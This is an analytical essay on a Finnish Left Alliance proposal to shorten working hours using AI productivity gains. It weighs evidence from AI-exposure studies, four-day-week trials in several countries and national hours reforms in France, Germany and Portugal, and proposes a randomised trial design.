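Research on AI "exposure", the degree to which AI could affect the tasks in an occupation, gives conflicting results on hours. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, in which about 124,000 people outside the technology sector each recorded one day. After ChatGPT's release, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. Over the whole period, the difference was 2.25 hours,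 and it fell by about half when the researchers compared people within the same occupation.

An increase of 3.75 hours is surprisingly large for the first year of a new tool. The diaries do not show who used AI, so other changes in the same occupations in 2023 could have contributed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites contrary evidence from Dominski and Lee, who found that increases in AI exposure went with shorter hours in a large US household survey. But they also found lower employment and higher unemployment, so the shorter hours may well reflect a lack of work rather than paid time off. The Danish study deserves more weight than either finding on the average effect of using chatbots up to the end of 2024, because it identifies the users and takes their hours from official records.

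Jiang and colleagues found that working days lengthened most where a few employers dominated hiring and where companies faced strong competition for customers. They explain that workers in the first case had little power to demand time off, while in the second the gain went largely to customers. This supports the Left Alliance's view that workers will not get the time automatically, but it also suggests that stronger unions or a new law would help less in industries where competition has already turned the gain into lower prices. In Finland, collective agreements set normal hours, which makes it harder for employers to lengthen the paid week but does not stop them from demanding more work within those hours.

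Danish users have not received the gain as pay either, at least on average. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved to a new occupation than for other employed workers, but too few moved to raise the average. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* reports higher earnings in exposed occupations in the United States, with little or no effect on unemployment, so some American workers may have received a share of the gain as pay. None of these studies shows AI users generally working fewer hours for the same pay, which is what the first package aims to achieve.

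### AI use in Finland and the 20 percent target

Finnish companies have been quick to try AI but slower to reorganise work around it. In a 2025 survey by the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health, about half of companies with at least ten employees said they used AI. Työelämä- ja tasa-arvovaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto TyVL 1/2026 vp* (2026), a statement by the Finnish parliament's employment and equality committee, reports this figure and places Finland among the leading EU countries in company use of AI.

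Finland's union confederations and employers' organisations gave a much lower figure for *systematic* use of AI, about 15 percent of companies, in a joint paper of March 2025, *Työmarkkinakeskusjärjestöjen yhteiset näkemykset tekoälyn hyödyntämisestä työpaikoilla*, and said most workplaces were still experimenting. The two figures are compatible, since a company where a few people use a chatbot counts towards the first but probably not the second.

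The committee gives no figure for the share of employees who use AI. It says AI is still used mainly by managers and specialists, so a shorter week tied to AI would at first go mostly to people in better-paid jobs. The typical company that uses generative AI encourages individual employees to experiment with it. Many companies have bought applications and trained staff, but fewer have looked for ways to redesign the whole business.

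Danish evidence suggests that a lack of employer support limits the savings. At workplaces where the employer did not promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had tried one at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and trained staff, 93 percent had tried one, 28 percent used one daily, and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. In the American survey by Lazer and colleagues, 83 percent of users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of those without it. Neither comparison proves that training caused the difference, because employers may train the people whose jobs suit AI best. But both are consistent with the party's decision to combine retraining with shorter hours.

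National figures do not yet show an obvious surge in productivity. Productivity growth in Finland's private sector slowed to 1.4 percent in 2025. If AI saved Finland's whole workforce as much time as it did in Korea, the gain would equal about one year's growth at that rate. That would allow a one-time cut of half an hour in a 37.5-hour week.

The government wants AI to raise productivity in public administration by 20 percent by 2031. Over five years from 2026, that is about 3.7 percent a year, more than two and a half times the private sector's growth in 2025. In Denmark, the chatbots of 2024 saved an average of 3 percent of working time, which would cover less than a sixth of the 20 percent target. Newer tools can do more, but public offices would have to install them, train their staff and reorganise the stages of work that AI does not speed up.

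The target is also close to the gain that a 30-hour week in municipal offices would require. If employees took all of the targeted gain as shorter hours, a 37.5-hour week would fall to 31.3 hours. Output and the wage bill would stay the same, so the state would have no savings from the reform to put towards its deficit.

### The doubt in the party's own case

Jokelainen does not believe the government will get its 20 percent under current plans. In the Left Alliance's September release, she was responding to an update of the "digital compass", the government's guidelines for digitalisation up to 2030. She called the policy naively optimistic and compared investing in AI without the necessary skills to buying a bicycle that nobody can ride. However, her own parliamentary group's first package depends on productivity gains of the kind she doubts.

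In the same release, she accused the government of failing to recognise how far-reaching the change will be, and asked how people would make a living if it caused widespread unemployment. She thinks the government expects too much from AI in one respect and too little in another, and these criticisms can both be right if the early gains are small and the later ones large. But the party wants to start on shorter hours during the next parliamentary term, which may be too early for the large gains.

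The evidence supports her on the importance of skills, and other parties have accepted a similar argument. Experts told the employment and equality committee that AI would affect productivity more widely only if workplaces used it far more comprehensively, and that many organisations had not made other investments to support it or reorganised their work. The committee, which includes members from government and opposition parties, concluded in February that workplaces needed to expand skills considerably. Koskela took part in the decision.

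Her criticism therefore does not rule out the first package, but if the gain depends on training, the training in the second package has to come before any large cut in hours. KU's report of the packages does not mention such an order. Putting training first would delay the most popular part of the programme, and training takes up working time before it saves any.

A trial is one way to deal with the uncertainty, because it can test whether a workplace maintains its output in fewer hours even if nobody knows the size of the gain in advance. If output falls, the employer can return to the old hours. A trial alone would not show that AI had made the difference, since staff might also work faster, skip breaks or drop useless meetings. To show that, the organisers would need to compare the results with those of similar workplaces that adopted AI without shortening hours. They would also need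 to track the workload of reviewers and other departments, which may increase. The results would apply only to the trial period and the tools in use at the time.

The alternative is a conditional rule, under which hours fall only after productivity has risen. A collective agreement could, for example, give employees half of any measured gain as time. If a public office reached the government's 20 percent, its 37.5-hour week would fall to 34.1 hours. With a gain of only 3 percent, the week would fall by about half an hour. The rule would not require deciding in advance whether Jokelainen or the government is right about AI. It also fits the conditional argument of the group's 2024 paper. A law that set a 30-hour maximum from a fixed date in the 2030s would cut hours even if productivity had not risen, unless it included a similar condition.

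But the two sides would have to agree on what to measure. Among the GitHub developers, commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, but the app marketplaces showed no increase in use. Employees would prefer to measure commits, while employers would prefer to measure use. At the software company, the official count of pull requests reflected the faster coding but not the heavier load on reviewers. Productivity is even harder to measure in public services, because a longer conversation with a patient improves the service but looks less productive when only appointments are counted.

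A conditional rule would also give the most free time to people in offices and technology companies, and little to hospital staff, unless the parties used a sector-wide or economy-wide average. It would do little for work-sharing, the group's other reason for shorter hours, because unemployed people need work whether or not productivity has risen.

The rule is still the better answer to the contradiction in the party's case, because it ties the cut in hours to the actual gain instead of a forecast. A trial could come first to test ways to measure output in different kinds of work. Employers and unions could then base a rule on the results, even if the trial's own savings were small.

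## The proposed trial of shorter hours and what earlier workplace trials found

Under the party's March paper, the Left Alliance's trial of shorter hours would cover several models of hours and pay, in companies and in the public sector. Koskela said in the party's May release that a broad trial of this kind would give the debate a firmer basis in fact. She had called for a pilot of a four-day week earlier in the current parliamentary term, when KU reported that the party had included one in its alternative budget.

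Both texts say that trials abroad have gone well. According to Koskela, productivity and employees' ability to cope have improved. The March paper says, a little more cautiously, that a four-day week can reduce sick leave and stress and raise productivity. There is fairly good evidence on stress and sleep but little on productivity, and none of the main trials tested whether AI makes shorter hours affordable.

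### Four-day weeks in private companies

In 2022, 61 British companies with about 2,900 employees tried a four-day week for six months at full pay. Most were service businesses, such as marketing firms. The companies planned to cut the working week from 40 hours to 32, but average hours fell from 38 to 34. Afterwards, 92 percent of the companies continued with shorter hours, and 30 percent made them permanent.

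Employees reported less burnout, anxiety and fatigue and fewer sleep problems, and 54 percent found it easier to combine their job with work at home. KU reported that staff at most workplaces got as much done in four days as in five. The pilot had no comparison group, so its evaluators could not separate the effect of shorter hours from anything else that changed in those six months. The companies also supplied business figures such as revenue, but revenue depends on prices and demand as well as on how much each employee produces.

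In July 2025, the sociologist Wen Fan and colleagues published a larger study in Nature Human Behaviour, with results from six English-speaking countries. It covered 2,896 people at 141 companies, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. The British pilot belonged to the same programme of trials, so the two results are not independent. Each company had about eight weeks to reorganise its work and cut time-wasting activities such as unnecessary meetings. Employees answered questions about their well-being just before the change and again after six months.

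Burnout fell, and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved. Well-being did not improve at 12 comparison companies that kept their normal hours. Employees in the trial also felt better able to do their work, but the researchers did not analyse company-wide productivity. Fan pointed out that more than 90 percent of the companies kept the four-day week, which suggests they were not worried about profits. That is reasonable indirect evidence, although a company might also keep the four-day week because it helps with recruitment or because staff would resent losing it.

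Average weekly hours fell from 39 before the trial to just over 34 during it, a smaller cut than "four-day week" implies, according to The Fiji Times' *'How we think about the future'*. The same proportional cut would shorten a Finnish 37.5-hour week to about 33 hours, still above the party's goal of 30.

### Public employers in Iceland and Sweden

Iceland's trials are closer to the public-sector half of the Finnish proposal. The city of Reykjavík ran one from 2015 to 2019, and the national government ran another from 2017 to 2020. Together they covered about 2,500 people, roughly 1 percent of the country's workforce, in offices, schools, social services and hospitals. Weekly hours fell from 40 to 35 or 36 with no change in pay.

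Staff reported fewer symptoms of stress and a better balance between work and family, and single parents said they managed their time better. The comparison group was only 354 people in administration. Many of the trial staff did quite different jobs, and the evaluators apparently did not adjust for differences between the two groups. Each workplace used its own indicators to track its services, so the trials produced no single figure for productivity. Unions and employers then wrote shorter hours into collective agreements, which covered 86 percent of the workforce by 2021.

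Sweden ran a better-designed trial in 2005 and 2006. Schiller and colleagues randomly assigned whole public workplaces to either a 25 percent cut in hours at full pay or their usual week. The 636 employees worked in social services, technical services, care and call centres, and the trial lasted 18 months. People on shorter hours slept better and felt less stressed, and on working days they had 53 more minutes for rest and recovery than the comparison group.

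The workplaces that shortened their hours were chosen at random, so unusually considerate employers cannot explain these differences. But the workplaces received full reimbursement for hiring extra staff. The results therefore apply to cases where someone else takes over the employees' remaining work, and do not show whether the same staff could do everything in three-quarters of the time.

### Finland's six-hour shifts

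Finland ran its own trials in the 1990s, after a recession had pushed unemployment to 17 percent. A working group appointed by President Martti Ahtisaari proposed testing the "six-plus-six" model of two six-hour shifts a day, which the sociologist Paavo Seppänen had devised in 1967. The Left Alliance and the Centre Party backed the model early, at a seminar in January 1995, while the conservatives opposed it, according to Anttila's dissertation *Reduced Working Hours* (2005).

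Anttila studied nine industrial companies that received no subsidy, most of which changed only one or two production lines with 10 to 20 workers each. Some saw large gains. At KWH Pipe, which makes plastic pipes, productivity rose by 42 percent and unit costs fell by 20.7 percent, with no cut in pay. At the lens maker Essilor, *Reduced Working Hours and Extended Operation Hours* (1999) reports that the machines ran 72 percent longer and the company hired seven people, with monthly pay unchanged. The publisher Otava used six-hour shifts in its printing department to avoid layoffs. It cut pay by 5 to 10 percent, hourly productivity rose by about 10 to 20 percent, and the company kept twelve jobs it would otherwise have cut.

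Anttila could not say how much of this came from the shorter hours. Besides cutting breaks, the companies introduced teamwork and new pay systems at the same time, and the workers gave up the extra days off they had won in the 1980s. Anttila also cites a much smaller estimate by Pekka Ilmakunnas, that a 1 percent cut in hours raised productivity by 0.4 percent in Finnish industry between 1968 and 1986. At that rate, a 20 percent cut would raise productivity by 8 percent, about a third of the 25 percent needed to maintain output.

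The public trials were larger. Between 1996 and 1998, 1,320 permanent employees in 20 municipalities, mainly in health and social care, cut their week to an average of 30 hours. Three municipalities tested six-hour shifts. The other 17 chose their own models, such as a regular day off or a whole week off. Employees reported less exhaustion under all the models, and six-hour shifts reduced conflict between work and family the most. Staff also thought that services had become better and easier to access.

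Extra staff may explain part of that relief. The municipalities hired about 580 substitutes, typically for 30 hours a week, and the state paid half their wages. If all of them worked at the same time, they added about 17,400 hours a week, while the permanent staff worked only about 9,900 fewer. Many units probably had more working hours than before. Few of the substitutes found new work after these jobs ended.

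KU attributes the end of the six-plus-six trials to opposition from employers, and Anttila confirms that employers' associations strictly opposed shorter hours with higher hourly pay. There were other reasons too. The law that allowed the state to subsidise the substitutes expired at the end of 1998. The labour ministry had hoped to recruit new pilot companies, but the plans failed when the companies' economic situation changed. Helsinki spent two years negotiating a trial in home care and parking control before the plan collapsed.

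Some workers also resisted, even at full pay. A shorter shift with hardly any breaks disrupted the rhythm of the day and left less time to talk to colleagues. Anttila calls the model "technically clever" but "socially insensitive". Some of the factories still kept six-hour shifts for years.

These trials cut hours by different amounts. The table shows how much hourly productivity would have to rise after each cut to keep output the same without extra hiring.

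| Trial | Weekly hours | Gain needed with the same staff | Public money for extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| British pilot | 38 to 34 | 12% | None |
| Fan and colleagues | 39 to just over 34 | about 14% | None |
| Iceland | 40 to 35 or 36 | 11–14% | None |
| Swedish randomised trial | 39 to 29 | 34% | Full cost |
| Finnish municipalities | about 37.5 to 30 | 25% | Half of wages |
| Finnish factories | 40 to 30 | 33% | None |

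Service employers that got no public money for new staff cut hours by about 10 to 13 percent. The cuts of 20 percent or more came with subsidised hiring or, in the factories, with machines running for longer. Giving office or hospital staff a 30-hour week without hiring more people goes well beyond what the large trials tested.

### Smaller workplaces and the STTK report

In a review for the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health, *Workplace-level interventions and trials of working time reduction*, Karhula, Anttila and colleagues (2023) found that cutting working hours by 20 to 25 percent without reducing pay improved employees' perceived sleep quality and work-life balance. Muscle and joint problems became less common. Employees were generally more satisfied with their jobs but felt that work had become more intense. Productivity was maintained in some trials, but very few studies had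 examined productivity or sick leave.

Kuokkanen's report for STTK came out in August 2026, about a week before the Left Alliance's packages. She analysed 13 studies and interviewed four managers and one employee at Finnish workplaces. She concludes that an employer usually cannot just shorten the week and expect the same results. STTK's *Reducing working hours can improve coping at work* (2026) also makes this point and adds that a successful change helps remove unnecessary tasks and reveals neglected problems.

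The managers she interviewed said that shorter hours had improved well-being without harming productivity. Their workplaces were small (10 to 98 employees), and Kuokkanen acknowledges that she mostly found organisations where the change had already succeeded. STTK, a union confederation, also has an interest in the subject. The interviews are more useful as examples of how employers solve practical problems than as evidence of the average effect of shorter hours.

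Pay is one of those problems. At the games company Fingersoft, employees can work a six-hour day for 90 percent of their pay. Those who choose a four-day week get 80 percent, because the company found that whole days off made teamwork harder. Between 25 and 30 percent of the staff have chosen shorter hours. If a six-hour day counts as 80 percent of normal time, as in the company's original trial, each hour worked on that schedule costs Fingersoft about 12.5 percent more than before. The March paper proposes testing intermediate pay models of this kind.

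Other firms keep pay the same and arrange the time off differently. Sercap, a company in northern Finland that repairs vehicle electronics, closes completely on its day off. Its owner had earlier tried taking Tuesdays off alone, but customers and colleagues kept calling him. The consultancy Third Rock gives everyone Friday afternoon off. During its trial, it tracked billed hours, overtime, revenue and profit, which is better measurement than in many larger trials.

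Shortening hours has been harder in care work. The child welfare company Särskild cut the week of seven full-time employees from 40 hours to 32 at full pay, but did not continue after the trial. Families and authorities still worked a five-day week, so employees often had to answer the phone on their day off. A Belgian non-profit with 60 employees cut its week from 36 hours to 30 and hired extra people for the trial year. It planned the change for about a year and a half, and later settled on 32 hours.

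A shorter week can also give managers a new way to put pressure on employees. At a New Zealand financial services company with 230 employees, managers treated the free day as a reward for working efficiently, and people who had not earned it felt they should remain available. Kuokkanen notes that shop stewards rarely took part in the trials she reviewed, except in the Finnish ones of the 1990s. The Left Alliance could reasonably require their involvement, since it asks in its second package for employees to have a say over AI.

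According to Helsinki Times, STTK proposes starting more narrowly, with more testing of shorter hours in night work, where employees need more time to recover.

### Objections to the evidence and the researchers' replies

Employers chose to join most of these trials, and a company that volunteers to pay five days' wages for four days' work may be unusually profitable or considerate. This was one reason Nature Human Behaviour rejected the first version of Fan's paper in March 2024. That version had no comparison companies, as the correspondence in the journal's *Peer Review File* shows. Fan and colleagues appealed and added the 12 comparison companies, which had attended an information session about the trials but had not joined. They argued that these employers presumably cared about their staff too, yet well-being there had not improved.

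This partly answers the objection by making it less likely that well-being rose simply because time had passed. But the comparison group made up only about a tenth of the participants, and the researchers surveyed it later than most of the trial companies. The companies that stayed out may also have known that a shorter week would not suit them. Fan and colleagues accept that they have probably overestimated the effect on an average company.

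Random assignment would solve much of this. The researchers replied that it was extremely difficult to find companies willing to assign staff randomly, and that many companies were too small to split into groups. The Swedish trial avoided the size problem by assigning whole workplaces. It also had public employers and public funding, which a Finnish government could provide.

Another criticism was that employees reported the results themselves and might exaggerate to keep their day off. Fan and colleagues answered that satisfaction with time rose by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while satisfaction with finances, relationships and life as a whole rose by only 0.5 to 0.8. They argued that people who wanted to make the trial look good would have raised all their answers. This is partly convincing, although a person hoping to keep a free day might well exaggerate most about time.

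Objective data are scarce. About half of the companies did not give Fan and colleagues figures on sick leave. Physical measurements gave mixed results in a study by Lindfors and colleagues of 87 women caring for older people in Sweden, some of whom moved from seven-hour to six-hour days. Diastolic blood pressure rose only in the comparison group, which favours shorter hours, but long-term blood sugar improved only in that group.

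Follow-up was usually short. Kuokkanen cites a review by Timothy Campbell in which some academic studies found that the benefits weakened or disappeared over time. Fan and colleagues found that well-being was still above its starting level on every measure after 12 months, though job satisfaction had slipped back a little. They could follow up only at companies that had kept the shorter week, so their 12-month results leave out companies where it failed.

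The trials' most important weakness for the Finnish proposal is that the companies changed several things at once. They had eight weeks to remove useless meetings before anyone got a day off, and better-organised work could improve well-being even without a shorter week. One reviewer also doubted that "working smarter" could make up for eight lost hours, especially in health care. Fan and colleagues replied that care employers benefit from fewer resignations, and that hiring fell on average during the trials. Lower turnover saves money, but it does not staff the ward hours that a shorter week leaves uncovered.

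### A trial that would test the AI claim

To separate the effect of AI from that of better rest or fewer meetings, the trial needs four groups: one gets new AI tools, one gets shorter hours, one gets both and one gets neither. All four should have the same eight weeks to reorganise their work, so that the effect of reorganising cancels out.

No employer could keep AI out of the comparison groups entirely, because many companies already use it and employees use their own chatbots. A realistic trial would compare the tools a workplace already has with a package of new tools, training and redesigned tasks. The organisers would need to record AI use in every group.

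The organisers should assign whole workplaces at random, since colleagues share tasks and would share any new tools. Employers assigned neither shorter hours nor AI tools could receive one or the other after the trial, which would give them a reason to take part. Private companies would still be volunteers, but the organisers could draw public-sector workplaces from a full list, which would make the results there apply more widely.

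Desk work and care work need separate trials. An office trial should keep the number of staff fixed, to test whether the same people can produce as much in fewer hours. The main outcome could be the number of finished cases that the customer or the next department accepts, along with errors and the workload of the people who check the results. In care, somebody has to cover the missing hours, so the main outcome should be the number of replacement hours needed to keep the same standard of service, with waiting times and patient safety as checks.

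The organisers should publish these outcomes and the largest fall in output they would accept before the trial starts, so that neither side can pick the most convenient figure afterwards. Three percent might be a sensible limit for office work, because a fall of that size at full pay would raise unit labour costs by about the same amount. Sick leave and working time should be measured from records, including records of calls and messages answered on days off. Two years of follow-up would show whether the effects last and allow comparisons between the same seasons in different years.

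Such a trial would have to be large. For a survey measure such as burnout, the number of employees needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, m is the number of employees per workplace, and ρ is how closely colleagues resemble one another. The two constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If d is 0.2 (a small effect), m is 20 and ρ is 0.05, each group needs about 760 people in 38 workplaces. Four groups in each of two kinds of work would need about 6,100 employees in 300 workplaces, twice as many employers as in the study by Fan and colleagues.

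About 1,500 people in the care half would move from 37.5 hours a week to 30. Covering the lost hours would also take some 380 extra people on 30-hour weeks, before any saving from AI.

Testing several models of hours and pay, as the March paper proposes, would make the problem worse. Each additional pay model would require two more groups for each kind of work, one with new AI tools and one without, adding about 150 workplaces in all. The party would learn more by testing one cut in hours at full pay, then running a smaller trial of other pay models later, than by testing many versions in a handful of workplaces each.

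### Results that would count for and against the proposal

In offices, the pattern across the four groups matters more than the result in any one group. The figures below are invented and show output per employee, with the "neither" group set at 100.

| AI only | Shorter hours only | Both | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 90 | 99 | AI makes up for the lost hours |
| 103 | 99 | 102 | Shorter hours work even without new AI |
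| 103 | 85 | 88 | AI does not cover the cut |
| 120 | 85 | 102 | AI covers the cut, but at a high price in lost growth |

If shorter hours reduce output to 90 and AI brings it back to 99, the party's central claim holds for that kind of work. If output is 99 with shorter hours alone, that would be good news for employees but would undermine the argument based on AI, because shorter hours would not have to wait for the technology. This result would also fit the earlier trials best, since companies in those trials freed up the time by reorganising work. An output of 88 in the group with both shorter hours and AI would count against the proposal at full pay, at least with the AI tools available at the time.

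The case where AI alone raises output to 120 would be the hardest to judge. Staff with AI and shorter hours produce slightly more than they did before the trial, but 15 percent less than competitors who use the same AI and work a full week. A trial can measure that difference in output, but voters and negotiators would have to decide whether the free time is worth it.

In care, the trial would support the AI claim if the group with AI needed clearly fewer replacements than the group without it, as in the earlier nurse example, where the extra staff needed fell from 25 to 19 percent. Savings from lower sick leave and turnover might cover some of the remaining cost. If both groups needed as many replacements, shorter hours in care would depend on public spending, whatever the results in offices.

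The organisers should test Koskela's argument about burnout separately, by checking whether exhaustion falls in the groups with shorter hours compared with those on a normal week, and whether it stays lower in the second year without a rise in unpaid work. To measure work sharing, they should count how many unemployed people got jobs through the trial and how many still had one a year after it ended, because most of the substitutes of the 1990s did not.

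## What happened when whole countries cut working hours

Pekonen hopes that shorter hours would spread work more evenly across the labour market. Even a well-run workplace trial couldn't confirm this, because it can show how many people the participating employers hire but not what happens when every employer in the country has to pay more for an hour of work. National reforms are better evidence because they changed hours at thousands of companies that had not volunteered. Most of these reforms gave people more free time with a fairly small loss of output, but there is little sign that they created jobs.

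### Why the amount of work is not fixed

If a company's 100 employees go from 37.5 to 30 hours a week and the amount of work stays the same, the company needs 125 people. The Left Alliance's March paper argues more defensively that shorter hours can protect existing jobs. If AI raises productivity by 25 percent and customers want no more than before, 80 people can do the work on the old hours and 20 lose their jobs, whereas all 100 keep their jobs if the week is cut to 30 hours.

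Both calculations assume a fixed amount of work. Hunt (1998), in *Hours Reductions as Work-Sharing*, sets out the standard objection. If shorter hours raise production costs, the company produces less, needs less labour and has a reason to replace people with machines, so the number of jobs can fall along with hours. This can happen even if the hourly wage stays the same, because each extra employee brings fixed costs, such as recruitment and training, and the company may find overtime cheaper than hiring. The AI example has a similar weakness, because a company that keeps all 100 people may lose customers to a competitor that dismisses 20 and cuts its prices.

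One reply is that people produce more per hour when they work less, which limits the rise in costs. But the larger this gain, the fewer new staff the company needs, and the less work there is to share with people who are already unemployed. If output per hour rises by 25 percent, the company doesn't need to hire anyone.

Costs also rise less if unions accept smaller pay increases for a few years or the state subsidises employers. Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, add that employers with power over the labour market may be able to pay more per hour without cutting jobs. Shorter hours might also attract people who can't work a full week. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether cutting hours raises or lowers employment.

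### France's 35-hour week

In 1998 France announced a cut in the full-time week from 39 hours to 35 at the same monthly pay, which implied an 11.4 percent rise in hourly wages. The law took effect in 2000 for firms with at least 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Firms that signed an agreement to shorten hours could claim lower payroll taxes on their low-paid staff.

In *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*, Carry, Montialoux and colleagues (2026) used the two-year gap to measure the results. They followed firms from 1994 to 2001 and compared those that had 22 to 48 employees before the reform with those that had 10 to 18. If the two groups developed in parallel before the law, a later difference between them is probably due to it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and most of the studies below use some form of it.

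The average week fell by about two hours more in the larger firms than in the smaller ones, some of which also switched early. Total hours worked fell by 6 percent and value added (sales minus purchased inputs) by only 1 percent. The number of jobs did not change.

Hourly pay for full-time staff in the larger firms rose by about 4 percent relative to the smaller firms. This was much less than 11.4 percent, partly because it had slipped between the announcement and the start of the reform. The tax cuts covered about 60 percent of the average rise in hourly pay. France therefore gained no jobs despite having both some pay restraint and a subsidy.

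Carry and colleagues also used differences in how many full-time and low-paid employees firms had to estimate what would have happened without the subsidy. The shorter week alone would have reduced jobs by 4 percent, total hours by 9.5 percent and value added by 1.6 percent. This estimate assumes the effects grew in proportion to a firm's exposure to each part of the reform. However, employment also fell by about 4 percent in firms with many full-time staff and little benefit from the tax cuts, and a comparison of local labour markets gave a similar result.

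For each job saved, France gave up tax revenue equal to 63 percent of a year's gross wage, before counting any savings on benefits. The shorter week would otherwise have destroyed these jobs, so the spending only kept employment at its earlier level.

Although total employment in France did not change, jobs shifted from lower-skilled to higher-skilled workers. In *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (2026), Roussille, Carry and colleagues report that firms hired enough extra higher-skilled workers to make up for that group's shorter hours, while employment and earnings fell among lower-skilled workers. Work-sharing therefore happened among higher-skilled workers, who needed it least.

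Earlier studies of the reform also found no general increase in jobs. Estevão and Sá (2008) compared employees of large and small firms and found no effect on total employment, though more people changed jobs as firms shed workers who had become more expensive. In *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy*, Chemin and Wasmer compared a region where the law was less strict for historical reasons with the rest of the country and found no significant difference in employment. Both results fit the newer study if the tax cuts made up for the jobs lost.

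*The Effects of reducing working hours on Employment* compares the French labour ministry's forecasts with its later evaluations. It finds that the largest difference was that hours fell less than the forecasts had assumed.

France had also tried work-sharing in a recession. In 1982 it cut the week from 40 hours to 39 at full pay and added a fifth week of holiday. Hunt writes that all sides judged the law a failure within a year, apparently because unemployment kept rising. That was a poor test, since unemployment might have risen without the law. The government had planned to cut the week further, to 35 hours, but abandoned the goal as the franc fell and deficits grew, according to *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*.

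### West German agreements and the Portuguese law

In West Germany, unions negotiated shorter hours industry by industry, with the stated aim of reducing unemployment. The metalworkers' union IG Metall won a 38.5-hour week after a long strike in 1984 and reached 35 hours in 1995. Other industries followed at different times, so Hunt could compare them over the decade to 1994.

Actual hours fell almost as much as agreed hours. For each hour cut, real hourly pay rose by 2 to 2.4 percent relative to industries that made no cut. Since one hour is 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week, workers kept nearly all their weekly pay. Employment appears to have declined, but Hunt could not estimate the size of the decline precisely. In the version published a year later, *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999), Hunt says only that the policy "may have reduced employment". She did not measure output, but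 she notes that fewer jobs may mean it fell too.

Portugal offers a cleaner test because the state did not subsidize employers. A 1996 law cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40 in two steps, and employers were not allowed to reduce monthly pay. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) compares firms that had at least one employee above the new limit with firms that had none.

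Average hours in the affected firms fell by about 2.5 a week, and the hourly wage rose by 6 percent. Employment fell by about 2 percent and sales by 4 percent, although sales per hour rose by 4.4 percent. The firms reduced their workforce mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. This is a problem for the work-sharing argument, because unemployed people depend on new vacancies.

Some Portuguese firms had already shortened their hours through collective agreements before the law. Their hourly wages rose too, but productivity rose proportionally, and neither jobs nor sales declined. These firms were more productive to begin with, and firms that could shorten hours cheaply were more likely to do so early, so the comparison doesn't prove that agreements work better than laws for the same firm. It does suggest that a law forces shorter hours on firms with good reason to avoid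 them.

The Portuguese estimates are less certain than they look. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, a 2022 version of the study by two of its three authors, Lopes and Tondini, found only a small and insignificant fall in employment, with sales steady or even higher. Asai and colleagues also cite a study by Raposo and van Ours in which employment grew more in the regions and industries that the law affected most. *How working time reduction affects jobs and wages* (2010), also by Raposo and van Ours, found that employees whose hours were cut became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, while people who already worked less than 40 hours became more likely to lose theirs. Shorter hours for full-time staff may therefore have made part-time jobs less secure.

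### The results across countries

Batut and colleagues studied the French and Portuguese reforms together with those in Italy, Belgium and Slovenia. Using data on 32 industries in 23 European countries from 1995 to 2007, they compared industries where many people worked more than the new limit with industries where few did. In the more exposed industries, annual hours per worker fell by a further 1.3 percent. If employers had shared all the lost hours among additional workers, employment should have risen by about the same amount, but it fell by 2.3 percent. That estimate is too imprecise to show that the reforms destroyed jobs, but Batut and colleagues conclude that it rules out full work-sharing.

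| Reform | Cut in the full-time week | Hourly pay | Jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, with tax cuts | 39 to 35 hours | +4% for full-time staff | No change | −1% |
| France, estimate without tax cuts | 39 to 35 hours | As above | −4% | −1.6% |
| West Germany | 40 to as little as 35 hours | +2 to 2.4% per hour cut | Probably fewer | Not measured |
| Portugal, by law | 44 to 40 hours | +6% | −2% | −4% (sales) |
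| Portugal, by earlier agreement | Towards 40 hours | Up | No fall | No fall (sales) |
| Five European reforms | 2 to 8 hours on paper | +1.8%, not significant | −2.3%, not significant | −2.5%, not significant |

Batut and colleagues also list 13 earlier studies of national or industry-wide cuts. Seven found no effect on employment, three found a negative one, two were ambiguous and one was positive (the regional study by Raposo and van Ours).

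Among the countries studied, pay adjusted to the shorter week only in Canada, yet employment there still did not rise. This weakens the argument that pay restraint would make work-sharing succeed. Full pay is probably not the only obstacle, because employers also find it hard to replace one person's hours with another's. *The Effects of the Legal Minimum Working Time* (2026), by Carry, offers related evidence from a 2014 French law that set a minimum work week of 24 hours. Firms replaced women in part-time jobs with men working longer hours, but total hours still fell.

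Output in France fell much less than working hours, although lower-skilled workers and company profits bore the loss. The reforms seem to give some support to the Left Alliance's wish to take productivity gains as free time, but very little to Pekonen's hope of spreading work more evenly.

### Work-sharing and unemployment in Finland

Finland has high unemployment, which makes work-sharing attractive, but it also needs more hours of work in some occupations because its population is ageing. Finnish employers have rejected trials of shorter hours, citing labour shortages in some industries and the needs of older people, according to Kuokkanen's report for STTK. Finns worked slightly less than the EU average in 2021, at 34.9 hours a week against 36.2.

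An unemployed warehouse worker can't take over the hours that a nurse gives up, so a general cut in hours could worsen staff shortages without reducing unemployment. It might also reduce the labour supply further. Hunt found that when German men's working week fell by an hour, their working wives also worked about 0.2 hours less. But Kuokkanen cites research suggesting that shorter hours near the end of a career could help older employees stay in work longer. A targeted scheme for them would suit an ageing country better than a 30-hour limit for everyone.

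The case for shorter hours as a defence against technological unemployment is weakest in logistics, customer service and administration, where the March paper recommends them. Many of these jobs require less formal education, and lower-skilled workers were the ones who lost out when France cut working hours.

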